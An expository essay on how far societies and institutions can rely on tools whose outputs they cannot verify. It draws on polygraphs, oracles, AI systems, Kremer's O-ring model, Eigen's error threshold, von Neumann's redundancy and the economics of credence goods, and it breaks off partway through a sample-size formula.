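# How far societies can depend on tools whose outputs they cannot verify

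## What it means to depend on a tool that cannot be checked

Societies act on answers from many tools that most users cannot check, including thermometers, medical tests, oracles, credit ratings and AI models. A "tool" here is any device, procedure or system that people consult for answers or rely on for results. How far a society can safely rely on such a tool depends a good deal on whether anyone ever finds out that it was wrong.

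People who depend on a tool they cannot check may never learn when it has misled them. A ship's navigator could check his clock. He kept it set to the time of his home port and worked out his longitude by comparing it with local noon, since the earth turns one degree every four minutes. If the clock had drifted by four minutes, his longitude was wrong by one degree, and he found this out at the next harbour whose position he already knew. An employer who screens staff with a polygraph, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions, has no comparable check. The National Research Council reported in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) that most American police departments test their applicants this way. A department that turns away an applicant who fails never learns what kind of officer he would have made, and a spy who passes may keep his secret until he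 retires. The Council called the evidence on the polygraph's accuracy "scanty and scientifically weak", and much of it came from investigations of known events such as crimes rather than from screening.

Both cases have a ground truth, a fact against which someone could compare the output. The ship is at some longitude, and the applicant either lied or did not, but only the navigator can expect to learn the truth.

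### Verification and understanding

Verification means finding out whether an output is right by some means other than the tool itself. Understanding means knowing how the tool produces its outputs. Either can exist without the other. The label of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, has stated that its mechanism is unknown, but a trial can still show whether patients who take it stay awake. Conversely, a watchmaker in mid-ocean may understand every wheel in a clock and still not know whether it is running slow.

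Most people verify very little of what they believe, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that they are right not to try. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He had no evidence for either belief, but he had good reason to think that someone else did. The layman in Hardwig's account has not done the research and may be unable to learn how. He cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig argued that the layman's belief is still rational, because otherwise people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

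The argument has a condition attached. The layman's reasons for trusting an expert add nothing to the case for the claim itself, so a chain of people relying on one another is sound only if it ends with someone who possesses the evidence. Asking a second expert about the first makes the chain longer without removing the need for an end. (Laymen can look for bias or bad faith, and Hardwig thought such suspicions matter more coming from them than from an expert's peers, who can test the argument directly.)

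Hardwig's main example was a particle physics experiment whose published report had 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and the teams then went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events of the kind they wanted. According to Hardwig, many of the 99 would not know how a given number in the article had been produced, but somebody on the team would, so the others had good reason to rely on it. If nobody can compare a tool's outputs with the ground truth, its users have no such person to rely on and are relying on one another's trust in the tool.

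In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all. Most computer simulations meet the stronger definition, because they run through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to follow. Hardwig's physicists could divide an experiment among themselves until someone understood each part, but adding colleagues does not make a simulation understandable in the same way. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, allows for intermediate cases by treating opacity as a matter of degree.

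People have long asked whether users should worry when they cannot see how an instrument works. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, side with those who think people may believe a process's results without knowing how it works, provided it yields trustworthy results most of the time. This view depends on somebody being able to recognise a trustworthy result.

A sharper disagreement concerns who is accountable for the result. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely held view that scientists who depend on one another must trust, not just rely on, each other, and that it makes sense to trust only agents whom others can hold to account. Scientists who use an essentially opaque AI system lack an agent to trust in this way, because no colleague understands the system on everyone else's behalf.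 *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that scientists rely on AlphaFold2, an opaque AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, without needing that kind of trust. The reply is a good one for AlphaFold2, but laboratories can determine a protein's shape by experiment when they need to. It is much less clear that the argument applies to a system whose outputs nobody can test.

### Grades of checkability

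Users can check some outputs at once. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication, without knowing where the numbers came from.

Other outputs show their errors after a delay, as the ship's clock did. The length of the delay matters because people keep building on the answer in the meantime. How they use the answer also matters, because it can prevent them from finding the error. A weather service can check its storm forecast whatever anyone does in response, since the storm either arrives or doesn't. But an employer who rejects a candidate because of a test never learns how that candidate would have done in the job, so after years of such decisions he knows only how the people he hired turned out.

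People can check other outputs only statistically, over many cases. Neither a wet afternoon nor a dry one refutes a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain. Over a thousand such forecasts, however, it should rain about three hundred times, and if it rains six hundred times, the forecaster is underestimating the chance of rain. Medical treatments often need the same kind of check, since a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered anyway. The same is partly true of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) examines how its predictions can count as scientific knowledge when no experiment has tested them and no known principle explains their success. Confidence in an untested structure must rest on the system's record with proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out, and that record is useful only to the extent that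 the untested proteins resemble the tested ones. A statistical check therefore needs someone to keep records, a sample of cases with known answers, and conditions that have not changed much since those cases were recorded.

For some questions, the only available check on a tool is another tool. Astronomers cannot check an image of a black hole by viewing it up close. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, collects data so sparse that many very different images fit them, so astronomers have to add assumptions about what the image should look like to choose one. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that machine-learning methods deserve trust in this work only where other methods supply independent checks. Such checks are hard to obtain. Doboszewski and Elder trace the problems with some proposed methods to the opacity and bias of simulations of the hot plasma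 around the black hole. Two imaging methods that both relied on the same flawed simulation could agree and both be wrong.

When tools' errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together, agreement between the tools is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose two tools each answer yes or no and each is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81 cases out of 100 and both are wrong in one, so when they agree they are right about 99 per cent of the time. If they always err together, they always agree and are right 90 per cent of the time, the same as either tool alone.

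A tool that checks other tools also needs checking. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) illustrates this with an example from Rousseau, in which a ruler who cannot observe a whole people appoints officials to do it, but then cannot see what the officials are doing. Appointing monitors to watch the officials raises the same problem. Schliesser expects this to happen with machines that check other machines too, and expects that skilled people will still be needed at some point in the chain.

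Finally, there are outputs that nobody can check. If a diviner reports that a dead ancestor is displeased, no later event can show whether the report is true, because any good or bad luck can fit either answer. Predictions about what would have happened under a policy that a government did not adopt are almost as hard to check, for a different reason. The question is meaningful, but nobody can observe the results of a policy that was never adopted.

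A tool's grade can change over time, and it depends on who is checking. A police force could raise its lie detector from nearly uncheckable to checkable as a statistic by keeping files on the applicants it rejected, or by hiring a few of them anyway. Hardwig could not tell whether his carburettor needed rebuilding, but a second mechanic could. Repairs are a standard example of what economists call a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The term applies even if someone else could judge the quality.

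### Usefulness and two kinds of dependence

The reliability of a tool is the share of its outputs that are right in the conditions where people use it. A tool can be highly reliable in this sense and still provide no information. If one employee in a thousand at an agency is a spy, a machine that clears everybody is right 999 times in a thousand, but it doesn't help identify spies because it gives the same answer for every employee.

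Usefulness is how much better a society does with the tool than without it. In a simplified form, for each question that people put to the tool,

U = v(r − r₀) + s − c

where r is the tool's reliability, r₀ is the share of right answers people would reach without it, v is the value of a right answer, s is whatever good the tool does regardless of whether it is right, and c is its cost. (The formula treats all errors as equally bad. In practice, missing a spy and dismissing an honest clerk are different kinds of loss.) For the navigator nearly everything lies in the first term. But a tool that does no better than guesswork, so that r equals r₀, is still useful if s is larger than c, and the usual reason for a large s is that the answer ends a quarrel or lets people get on with something.

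A society or institution can depend on a tool in two ways. It depends on accuracy when wrong answers reduce its output or safety. A hospital that types blood before a transfusion depends on accuracy because a wrong result can kill the patient. It depends on having an answer when it needs some accepted answer to act, but works much the same whether or not that answer is right. For example, two families might dispute the line between their fields after the old markers have gone. There is a correct answer, because the line did run somewhere, but if the families draw lots and abide by the result, they can both plough in the spring.

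One way to tell which kind of dependence a case involves is to imagine that someone secretly replaced the tool's answers with random ones. The hospital's patients would soon be in danger, while the families would notice nothing because their answers were already random. Many institutions fall between these cases. A court, for example, needs a verdict to close the dispute, but it also needs to convict the right person fairly often if punishment is to deter anyone.

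### Two claims about complex societies

The first claim is that a society cannot grow more complex than the usefulness of its tools allows. Complexity here means the number of specialised, mutually dependent roles and processes that a society maintains. Tainter (2006) defines it more broadly, as differentiation in structure and behaviour, degree of organisation, or both. The reasoning is that specialists build on one another's results, so bad answers spread and do increasing harm until the society becomes less complex or someone replaces the tool. If that is right, the complexity of a society that relies on a tool is evidence that the tool works.

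The claim is most vulnerable at the backward step. The formula includes s in usefulness, so a society's flourishing might show only that its tool was good at ending arguments. That success is evidence of accuracy only if it depended on the tool being right, and a tool can be central to public life without meeting that condition. The claim would be in serious doubt if a complex society had long depended on the accuracy of a worthless tool and stayed complex.

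The second claim is that institutions can rely for centuries on tools that carry no information. In *Limits of Truth*, an essay about AI systems more capable than their users, Pesce gives a precedent of roughly this kind when he writes that people built durable institutions around oracles. But durability alone does not establish the claim. An oracle's priests may have been well informed about the questions they were asked, or the people who consulted it may have ignored advice they thought foolish. In either case, the institution did not depend on answers that carried no information.

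The two claims are compatible. An institution that needs only an accepted answer can rely on a worthless tool indefinitely while the society around it uses other means to store grain and bring ships home. The claims would conflict if a society depended on a tool's accuracy, had no way to check it and kept going anyway, so those are the cases to look for.

No one kind of evidence is enough to find the limits of this dependence. Formal theory can show whether a limit on complexity follows from stated assumptions, but not whether any actual society meets them. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which buyers abandon a bad tool, though credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use, are a reason to doubt that they always will. Experimenters set the ground truth themselves, so they can measure whether users detect a bad tool, but their subjects take part for hours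 and have little at stake. Only historical and ethnographic records cover reliance that lasted centuries, and they seldom let anyone measure how accurate the answers were. Official investigators can compel testimony and take a device apart, and they sometimes establish facts that no user had. But they are usually called in after something has gone wrong, so their cases are poor evidence of how often tools fail.

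Observing deployed AI can show dependence as it forms. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, extend Hardwig's account to AI agents and warn that human review of the agents' work could lapse. User satisfaction is weak evidence that an AI system is reliable. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. Each satisfactory use can widen the gap, and severe failures may be too rare to close it, so a few good years with an AI system do not establish whether reliance on it is justified.

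## Formal theory: does a tool's reliability limit a society's complexity?

The idea that the usefulness of a society's tools limits how complex it can become seems to have no standard statement. *The Computational Power of a Human Society* (Wolpert and Harper, 2025) comes close with a model of social evolution that draws on computer science, but a society's power to compute is much broader than the accuracy of one tool. A case for the claim has to draw on other fields, where an economist and a chemist each derived a limit on how large a structure can grow when its parts make mistakes. The economist studied firms and the chemist studied molecules, so their results apply to whole societies only by analogy.

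### What an uninformative tool can add

Suppose a traveller comes to a fork where either road is equally likely to be right. If he guesses, he will be right half the time, so r₀ in the formula for usefulness is 0.5. If he follows a tool that is right with probability r, his success rate becomes r. Averaged over right and wrong turns, the tool's usefulness is v(r − 0.5), so a tool that is right half the time adds nothing.

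A tool that chooses correctly between two options only 30 per cent of the time can still be useful, because a user who knows its record can do the opposite and be right 70 per cent of the time. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) made the same point about machine parts in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He described the results of a part that errs half the time as irrelevant rather than incorrect. But a user must have checked the tool to know that its answers should be reversed.

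When one option is more likely to be correct than the other, even an informative tool may be worth nothing. If the left-hand road is correct nine times in ten, a traveller who always turns left succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A tool that is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever road is correct, will indicate the right-hand road on 26 of 100 journeys, correctly on 8 and wrongly on 18. The traveller therefore does better to ignore it.

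These sums limit what a tool can contribute, but not how complex the society around it can become, because a society with a worthless tool still has its ploughs and roads. It may also value the tool for something other than accuracy. The online book *An Unverifiable World* suggests that the oracle at Delphi mattered to the Greeks because it gave them somewhere to go for an answer before they acted, not because it was always right. That benefit is part of s in the formula. Deriving a limit on complexity from a tool's accuracy requires a reason why errors would do more damage as a society takes on more specialised roles.

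### Chains in which every step must succeed

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, supplied such a reason. He took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In his model a product takes n tasks. A worker's quality at a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that one can expect to survive his work. A q of 0.95 might describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone who always takes 5 per cent off the value. Mistakes are independent of one another, so the qualities multiply. Leaving out capital, expected output is

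y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where B is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. When every worker has the same quality, the product of the qs is qⁿ. With 100 tasks and 99 per cent reliability at each, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. With 99.9 per cent reliability it is 90 per cent. The difference between those two workers would be hard to notice at any single task, yet it multiplies output by almost two and a half. Hiring more people does not help, because the model does not allow a firm to replace one good cook with two mediocre ones.

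Kremer then let firms choose how many tasks to take on. Write B(n) for the value of each task when there are n of them, and assume that more complicated products are worth more, but by less and less. Output per worker is then qⁿB(n). One more task multiplies the first factor by q, which costs the firm a share of about 1 − q of its output, and it raises the second factor by the proportion B′(n)/B(n). The firm should keep adding tasks until the loss equals the gain:

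−ln q = B′(n)/B(n)

When errors are rare, −ln q is approximately the error rate. Suppose B(n) grows with the square root of n, so that the right-hand side is 1/(2n). A firm whose workers err one time in a hundred should then stop at about 50 tasks, and one whose workers err one time in a thousand should stop at about 500, so reliability directly limits complexity. Yet qⁿ is about 61 per cent for both firms, because the more reliable one attempts a harder project. If societies behave even roughly like this, one can infer little about how good their tools are from how often their projects fail.

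Kremer cited facts that fit the model, for example that rich countries specialise in complicated products like aircraft while poor ones make simpler things like textiles. He accepted that each of these facts could have other causes, so they do little more than make the model plausible.

A bad tool would enter the model as a low q at every task that uses it. In Kremer's example, an economy's production falls by 75 per cent when quality halves at only two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. The reward for skill at every other task also falls by 75 per cent, so people invest less in their skills and production falls further. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* extends the reasoning from a firm to a whole economy, where one firm's output is another's input and intermediate goods account for about half of revenue. If each round of production passes on half of a loss to the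 next, a loss of one unit grows to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two units. This effect, together with weak links in production and a few very productive sectors, is enough to generate fifty-fold differences in income between countries in the model.

The analogy with society is imperfect, however, because complexity, as the number of specialised roles, is not quite the same as Kremer's n. He says that dividing up an existing job does not raise n, since a mistake is no more likely if one worker puts on the bolt and another the nut. A waiter could count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the money) with a q of about 0.99 each. A society can therefore add many roles without adding ways to fail.

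People also work around unreliable inputs. When McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, it arranged its own production. Chinese factories provided schools and housing for their workers. Kremer notes that such firms expose themselves to breakdowns along a longer chain of their own. A society with a bad oracle may still be able to do the same, quietly arranging its important business so that it doesn't need the oracle.

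The loss depends on when someone notices the mistake, which is the most important point for tools that people cannot verify. Kremer considers production in stages, as in Rembrandt's studio, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the work so far was acceptable. The same reasoning applies to the chain of 100 steps at 99 per cent reliability. If nobody can tell a ruined product from a good one until the end, each success takes an average of 273 steps of work, since only 37 attempts in 100 come out right. If workers can spot and discard a ruined piece at once, the average falls to about 173. If they can also repair the faulty step and carry on, it falls to 101. The error rate at each step is the same in all three cases, so nearly all of the waste comes from finding mistakes late or being unable to repair them.

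### How much a society can copy without losing it

Societies also have to pass things on, and copying brings errors of its own. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a self-replicating molecule could be before copying errors destroyed the information in it. The molecule is a string of L symbols, and each symbol has a probability u of changing when the string replicates. The probability of a perfect copy is (1 − u)ᴸ, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Let σ be the number of copies that the original string leaves for each one that an average mutant leaves. In each round, natural selection multiplies the original's numbers relative to the mutants by σ, while copying errors reduce them by a factor of e^(−uL). The original survives only if σe^(−uL) is greater than 1, and taking logarithms gives

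L < ln σ / u

If the original reproduces ten times as fast as the mutants and one symbol in a thousand is copied wrongly, the maximum length is 2.303/0.001, or about 2,300 symbols. If the original reproduced a hundred times as fast, the maximum would only double, but cutting the error rate to one in ten thousand would raise it to about 23,000. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster wrote in 1977 that beyond the limit the information will "disintegrate irreversibly" (quoted in Altenberg 2019, *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*).

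Craft knowledge is in a similar position. When shipwrights teach apprentices who later teach their own, L is the number of details that matter, u is the chance that an apprentice learns any one of them wrongly, and σ measures how strongly events favour the yards that still have everything right. For ships σ may be large, because customers avoid a yard whose ships sink. But if nobody can tell good copies from bad ones, σ equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the maximum L is also 0. However careful the apprentices are, errors will eventually build up in anything that neither customers nor events correct. A diviner's manual might gather errors for centuries, which would be ruinous for an institution that needs correct answers but would not matter to one that can use any answer.

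Viruses with RNA genomes allow a rough test of the formula. According to *Structure and Expression of Large (+)RNA Genomes of Viruses of Higher Eukaryotes*, the enzymes that copy these genomes make about one error in 10,000 symbols, and most of the genomes are 4,000 to 12,000 symbols long. The formula gives limits in that range if σ is between about 1.5 and 3.3. This agreement is encouraging, but the test is weak because σ was chosen afterwards to fit the observed lengths. The review also mentions stability and packaging as influences on genome size.

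The nidoviruses, a group that includes the coronaviruses, have some of the longest RNA genomes, and those with larger genomes carry an enzyme called ExoN that corrects copying errors. *Discovery of the First Insect Nidovirus* reports the enzyme in a virus only distantly related to those known before, and treats this as essentially independent evidence that ExoN is associated with large genomes. But encoding a checking mechanism takes up space in the genome. *The Footprint of Genome Architecture in the Largest Genome Expansion* describes the resulting trap, known as the Eigen paradox. A primitive molecule that copies itself inaccurately must stay short, and a short molecule has no room for the machinery that would let it copy accurately. Poor societies may face a mild version of this trap if they need inspectors, archives and laboratories to become more productive but cannot yet afford them.

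Biologists have also found reasons not to treat the limit as rigid. Petrone, Grove and colleagues (2024), in *A ~40-kb flavi-like virus does not encode a known error-correcting mechanism*, describe a virus outside the nidoviruses with a genome of about 40,000 symbols. It may correct errors in some way that nobody has recognised, but on present evidence its genome is much longer than the limit should allow. Mutation rates fall as genomes grow from viroids (tiny infectious RNAs) to bacteria, but they rise with genome size among eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have nuclei.

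The theory predicts a sharp limit only under some assumptions. The derivation above treats one string as much better than all the others. *The mathematics of Darwin's theory of evolution* reports numerical work that shows no error threshold when fitness varies smoothly, so that a slightly wrong copy is only slightly worse. Much of social life is probably smooth in this sense. A recipe with a little too much salt still feeds people, and courts can still settle most cases when one clause of the legal code is garbled. Where practices are like this, growing inaccuracy would probably make a society somewhat poorer rather than cause it to collapse at a particular level of complexity.

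### Building reliable systems from unreliable parts

Both limits assume that a system has to accept the error rate of its parts. Von Neumann had already shown that it does not. If three parts do the same job and the system adopts whatever answer at least two of them give, the result is wrong only when two or three parts are wrong together. When each part errs independently with probability ε, that happens with probability

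3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

If ε is 1 per cent, the vote gives the wrong result 0.03 per cent of the time. Using the vote at every step of Kremer's chain of 100 tasks raises the success rate from 37 to 97 per cent, even though no worker improves.

That calculation assumes that the vote counter never makes a mistake. If the counter also errs 1 per cent of the time, the error after the vote is 1.03 per cent, and the chain of 100 steps succeeds about 36 per cent of the time, slightly less often than without voting. As von Neumann observed, a system whose output comes from a single final part cannot be more reliable than that part. For example, if a government commissions three surveys and has one clerk summarise them, the summary cannot be more reliable than the clerk.

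Von Neumann found two limits on voting. If the voting parts err less than one time in six, repeated rounds can hold the error steady but cannot eliminate it. Parts that err 8 per cent of the time, for example, give a steady error of about 10 per cent. If the parts err more often than one time in six, each round brings the result closer to a coin toss. Redundancy therefore replaces one threshold with another. The one-in-six figure is for votes among three, and other designs have different thresholds, but a part has to be fairly reliable before voting with similar parts can control error over a long series of steps.

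The other limit is the amount of redundancy needed. To avoid relying on a single final part, von Neumann proposed sending every message along a bundle of many lines and reading it as a yes if at least 93 per cent of the lines were on. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, whose parts erred 0.5 per cent of the time, would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. He thought this impractical with the technology of the day. Once a system has that much redundancy, though, modest additions improve reliability greatly, and a quarter more lines would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable. Gács (1986) confirms that reliable computing with unreliable components requires massive parallelism, and adds that stored information decays unless the system actively maintains it.

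Voting cannot create information that none of the voters has. If three tools are each right half the time, their majority is also right half the time, and adding thousands more like them doesn't help. A hundred and one independent tools that are each right 60 per cent of the time give a majority that is right about 98 per cent of the time, provided the votes are counted correctly. A society can therefore do a lot with weak tools if it has many of them, their errors are independent, and each is right more than half the time.

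### When the parts share their mistakes

Independence is hard to achieve, and von Neumann called his own version of it unrealistic. Tools can share a designer or a source of data, and experts often learn from the same teachers. Suppose three tools each err 1 per cent of the time, and half of each tool's errors come from a common cause that makes all three wrong at once. The majority is then wrong in 0.51 per cent of cases, seventeen times as often as when the errors are independent. If only a tenth of the errors have a common cause, the majority is still wrong four times as often as with independent errors.

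Adding more tools of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Voting can cancel their independent errors, but a thousand tools with a shared cause of error will still all be wrong together in at least 0.5 per cent of cases. Investors who held many different mortgage securities before 2008 faced a similar problem, because the loans behind those securities could fail together.

Von Neumann saw that a system can also produce correlated errors by feeding its outputs back into itself. One of his examples is a simple memory device that should fire at alternate moments. If it misses once, it keeps firing at the wrong moments until it makes another mistake. His remedy was to shuffle the lines in each bundle so that a pulse did not keep returning to the part that had sent it. Institutions can have the same problem when they train new judges on old verdicts or calibrate a new tool against the one it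 will replace. The old tool's errors then count as correct answers, and comparing the two tools will not reveal them.

It is especially hard to estimate how often two tools err together when nobody can verify their outputs, because the estimate requires a set of cases with known answers. Without one, people can only assume that the tools err independently, and the arithmetic of voting gives only the reliability the tools would have if that assumption were true.

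### Diminishing returns

Redundancy, inspectors and archives all use resources, which connects the question to the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's account of why societies collapse. In a passage of *The Collapse of Complex Societies* reproduced in the blog post *How AI Is A Sign Of Collapse*, Tainter proposes that the return on continued investment in complexity eventually begins to decline, "at first gradually, then with accelerated force". Kremer similarly assumes that an extra task adds less value as products become more complicated.

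On Tainter's curve, diminishing returns would eventually stop a society from growing even if all its tools were perfect. A society that stagnates while relying on a bad tool may therefore have stagnated for this reason, so the case alone would not show that the tool was the cause. A bad tool also matters more as returns fall. While returns are high, a society has enough spare resources to absorb a good deal of waste and error. When more of its output goes to maintaining its complexity, the same errors use up a larger share of what is left.

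### An illustration with a worthless oracle

A hypothetical society produces 100 units a year by practices it can check, such as farming and building, and needs 85 to survive. It uses 3 units to maintain an oracle whose answers carry no information. That leaves 97 units, 12 more than it needs, so it can continue this way indefinitely. If the oracle also prevents quarrels that would have used up more than 3 units, as some historians might say court divination did, the society is better off with it. This calculation doesn't depend on how many specialised roles the society has.

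Now suppose that 40 of the 100 units require right answers, because the farmers open their irrigation channels on the day the oracle names. Without right answers the society produces 60 units, has 57 after paying for the oracle, and fails. If the lost output is in proportion to the share of wrong answers, the society survives when

60 + 40r − 3 ≥ 85

so r has to be at least 0.7. An oracle that is right half the time leaves it with 77 units, which is too few. More generally, if D is the number of units that depend on right answers, the society survives as long as D(1 − r) is no more than 12. With an oracle that is right half the time, it can let 24 units depend on the answers. With one that is right 88 per cent of the time, all 100 units can.

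The requirement becomes much stricter when answers build on one another. If the 40 units come from a process that needs ten right answers in a row, r has to be about 96.5 per cent, and if it needs a hundred in a row, about 99.6 per cent. Applied to societies, Kremer's result limits the part that depends on a tool's accuracy, and the limit gets tighter as more steps rely on one another without a check in between. The rest of the society can become as complex as its other resources allow.

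The example also shows that a society can infer little from having survived, only that the oracle's upkeep and the losses from its errors have so far been smaller than the surplus. Suppose the oracle is right half the time and the society lets 20 units depend on it. The society loses 10 units to wrong answers and 3 to the oracle's upkeep, and still has 87. After some decades, its rulers extend the oracle's authority to another 10 units. The oracle is still right half the time, but the society now loses 15 units to wrong answers, is left with 82, and fails.

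A society can also suffer by relying on a tool that really was accurate but no longer is. Suppose 40 units depend on an oracle that is right 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because its priests have long experience of the river. The society has 93 units left after its losses and what it spends on the oracle. If the river changes course and the oracle is then right only 60 per cent of the time, the society has 81. A society that had kept checking the oracle's answers against the floods could have noticed the change while it still had stores to live on.

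## When economic pressure replaces a bad tool

Unlike the hypothetical society in the previous section, real towns and firms compete with others that may have better tools. Economists have long argued that competition removes practices that do not work, even if nobody knows which ones they are. This argument depends on who bears the loss from a wrong answer and whether buyers can tell it was wrong.

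### Selection by results

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) questioned the assumption, standard in textbooks of his day, that firms choose the most profitable action. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap, so nobody can tell in advance which action will earn the most. Alchian argued that market selection works without this knowledge, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, however they reached their decisions.

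He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They chose it by luck, though an observer might credit them with foresight. By the same reasoning, a merchant whose almanac happens to give good sailing dates will outlast his rivals, even if he believes the almanac works by magic.

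Alchian argued only that a firm has to do better than its actual competitors to survive, just as a runner can win a race in which everyone loafs. If every merchant in a port uses the same worthless almanac, none of them loses business to the others by using it, so the almanac stays in use.

Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would remain after a thousand years. Alchian concluded that a firm's long life proves nothing unless we know how many firms started out. The same is true of an institution that has consulted an oracle for centuries.

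Even when luck plays no part, selection can be slow. Suppose the firms with a better tool start with 1 per cent of a market, and their size relative to the rest grows by 2 per cent a year. They will need about 232 years to reach half the market, or about 48 years if the growth rate is 10 per cent.

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists may treat firms as if they maximised their returns, because a firm that fell far short of doing so would be unlikely to stay in business for long. It did not matter to him whether the behaviour came from calculation, habit or chance. Applied to tools, Friedman's argument suggests that whatever has survived long competition is close to the best available, while Alchian's suggests only that it is not much worse than the tools rivals use.

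In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter challenged the argument. Genes carry a successful trait into the next generation, and Winter asked what does this for firms. If a firm profits from a decision it never repeats, its growth will not spread that decision. Rivals cannot easily learn from it either if the firm itself does not know what it did right. He also pointed out that selection has little force where competition is weak, since a firm with money to spare can keep using a bad tool for years.

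Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, credits Winter with trying to identify when selection would favour firms that maximise, then extends the critique. *A Tale of Two Classics* compares Friedman's reasoning to a mistake that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin found in their own field, the assumption that a trait must be useful because it exists.

Winter's point about copying is a particular problem for tools that nobody can check. A rich trader might consult an astrologer and also keep unusually careful accounts. His rivals can see both habits but not which one made him rich. If they copy both, the astrologer gains customers even if the trader's success came from his bookkeeping.

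### Who bears the loss

Economic pressure can remove a bad tool without anyone finding the fault, if the people who use the tool also bear the loss. A life insurer whose tables understate death rates will pay out more than it planned, and may go bankrupt before its staff find the mistake. A tool seller's profit, by contrast, depends on the quality buyers believe they are getting. If buyers cannot tell good tools from bad ones, a better tool will sell for the same price even though it costs more to make.

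George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows where this can lead, using second-hand cars. Sellers know what their cars are worth, while buyers know only the average. Suppose the cars are worth anything from nothing to £2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth half as much again to a buyer. At a price of £1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. Those cars are worth £500 on average to their owners and so £750 to buyers, who refuse to pay £1,000. If the price drops to £750, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth about £560 on average to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof discussed guarantees, brand names and licences as ways of preventing this.

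Akerlof's buyers, however, know the average quality of what is on sale. People who consult an oracle may greatly overestimate how reliable oracles are in general. In that case the market need not shrink, and worthless tools can sell very well for as long as customers don't learn from experience that their opinion is too high.

Experience often fails to correct buyers of credence goods, an idea Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. The expert who makes the diagnosis often also sells the cure, and a second opinion costs money. Darby and Karni argued that some fraud can therefore survive in a competitive market.

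Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer brought this literature together in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) and asked when the market can solve the problem by itself. In their basic model a customer has either a minor fault or a major one, and only the expert knows which. The major repair cures both faults, while the minor repair cures only the minor one. Two conditions matter most:

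- Verifiability: the customer can see which repair he received, though not which one he needed.
- Liability: the expert must deliver a repair that solves the problem.

Either condition is enough to make the expert provide the right repair, as long as customers are alike and stay with the expert who diagnosed them. Suppose a minor repair costs a garage £20 and a major one £60. If customers can verify the repair, the garage can charge £50 and £90. It then makes £30 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If the garage is liable for fixing the car but customers can't verify the repair, it could do the minor repair and bill for the major one, so it ends up charging a single price for any repair, say £70. It does the minor repair when that is enough, because it keeps more of the £70, and liability makes it do the major one when the car needs it.

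The solution works for garages because a customer knows whether his car runs. It is much less useful to a police department that tests applicants with a polygraph. The department can verify that the examiner carried out the test, but it cannot hold him liable for an error that nobody discovers. The solution also depends on the expert knowing the right answer. If an examiner sincerely believes in a worthless machine, changing the prices will not improve his advice, because he doesn't know that it is wrong.

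### How many outcomes it takes

Even when outcomes do come to light, someone has to collect enough of them. Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions on which a guess would be right half the time, and its users want to know whether it beats guessing. They accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference, in either direction, when there is none. They also want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If the tool is right with probability p, the number of recorded outcomes they need is approximately

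n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

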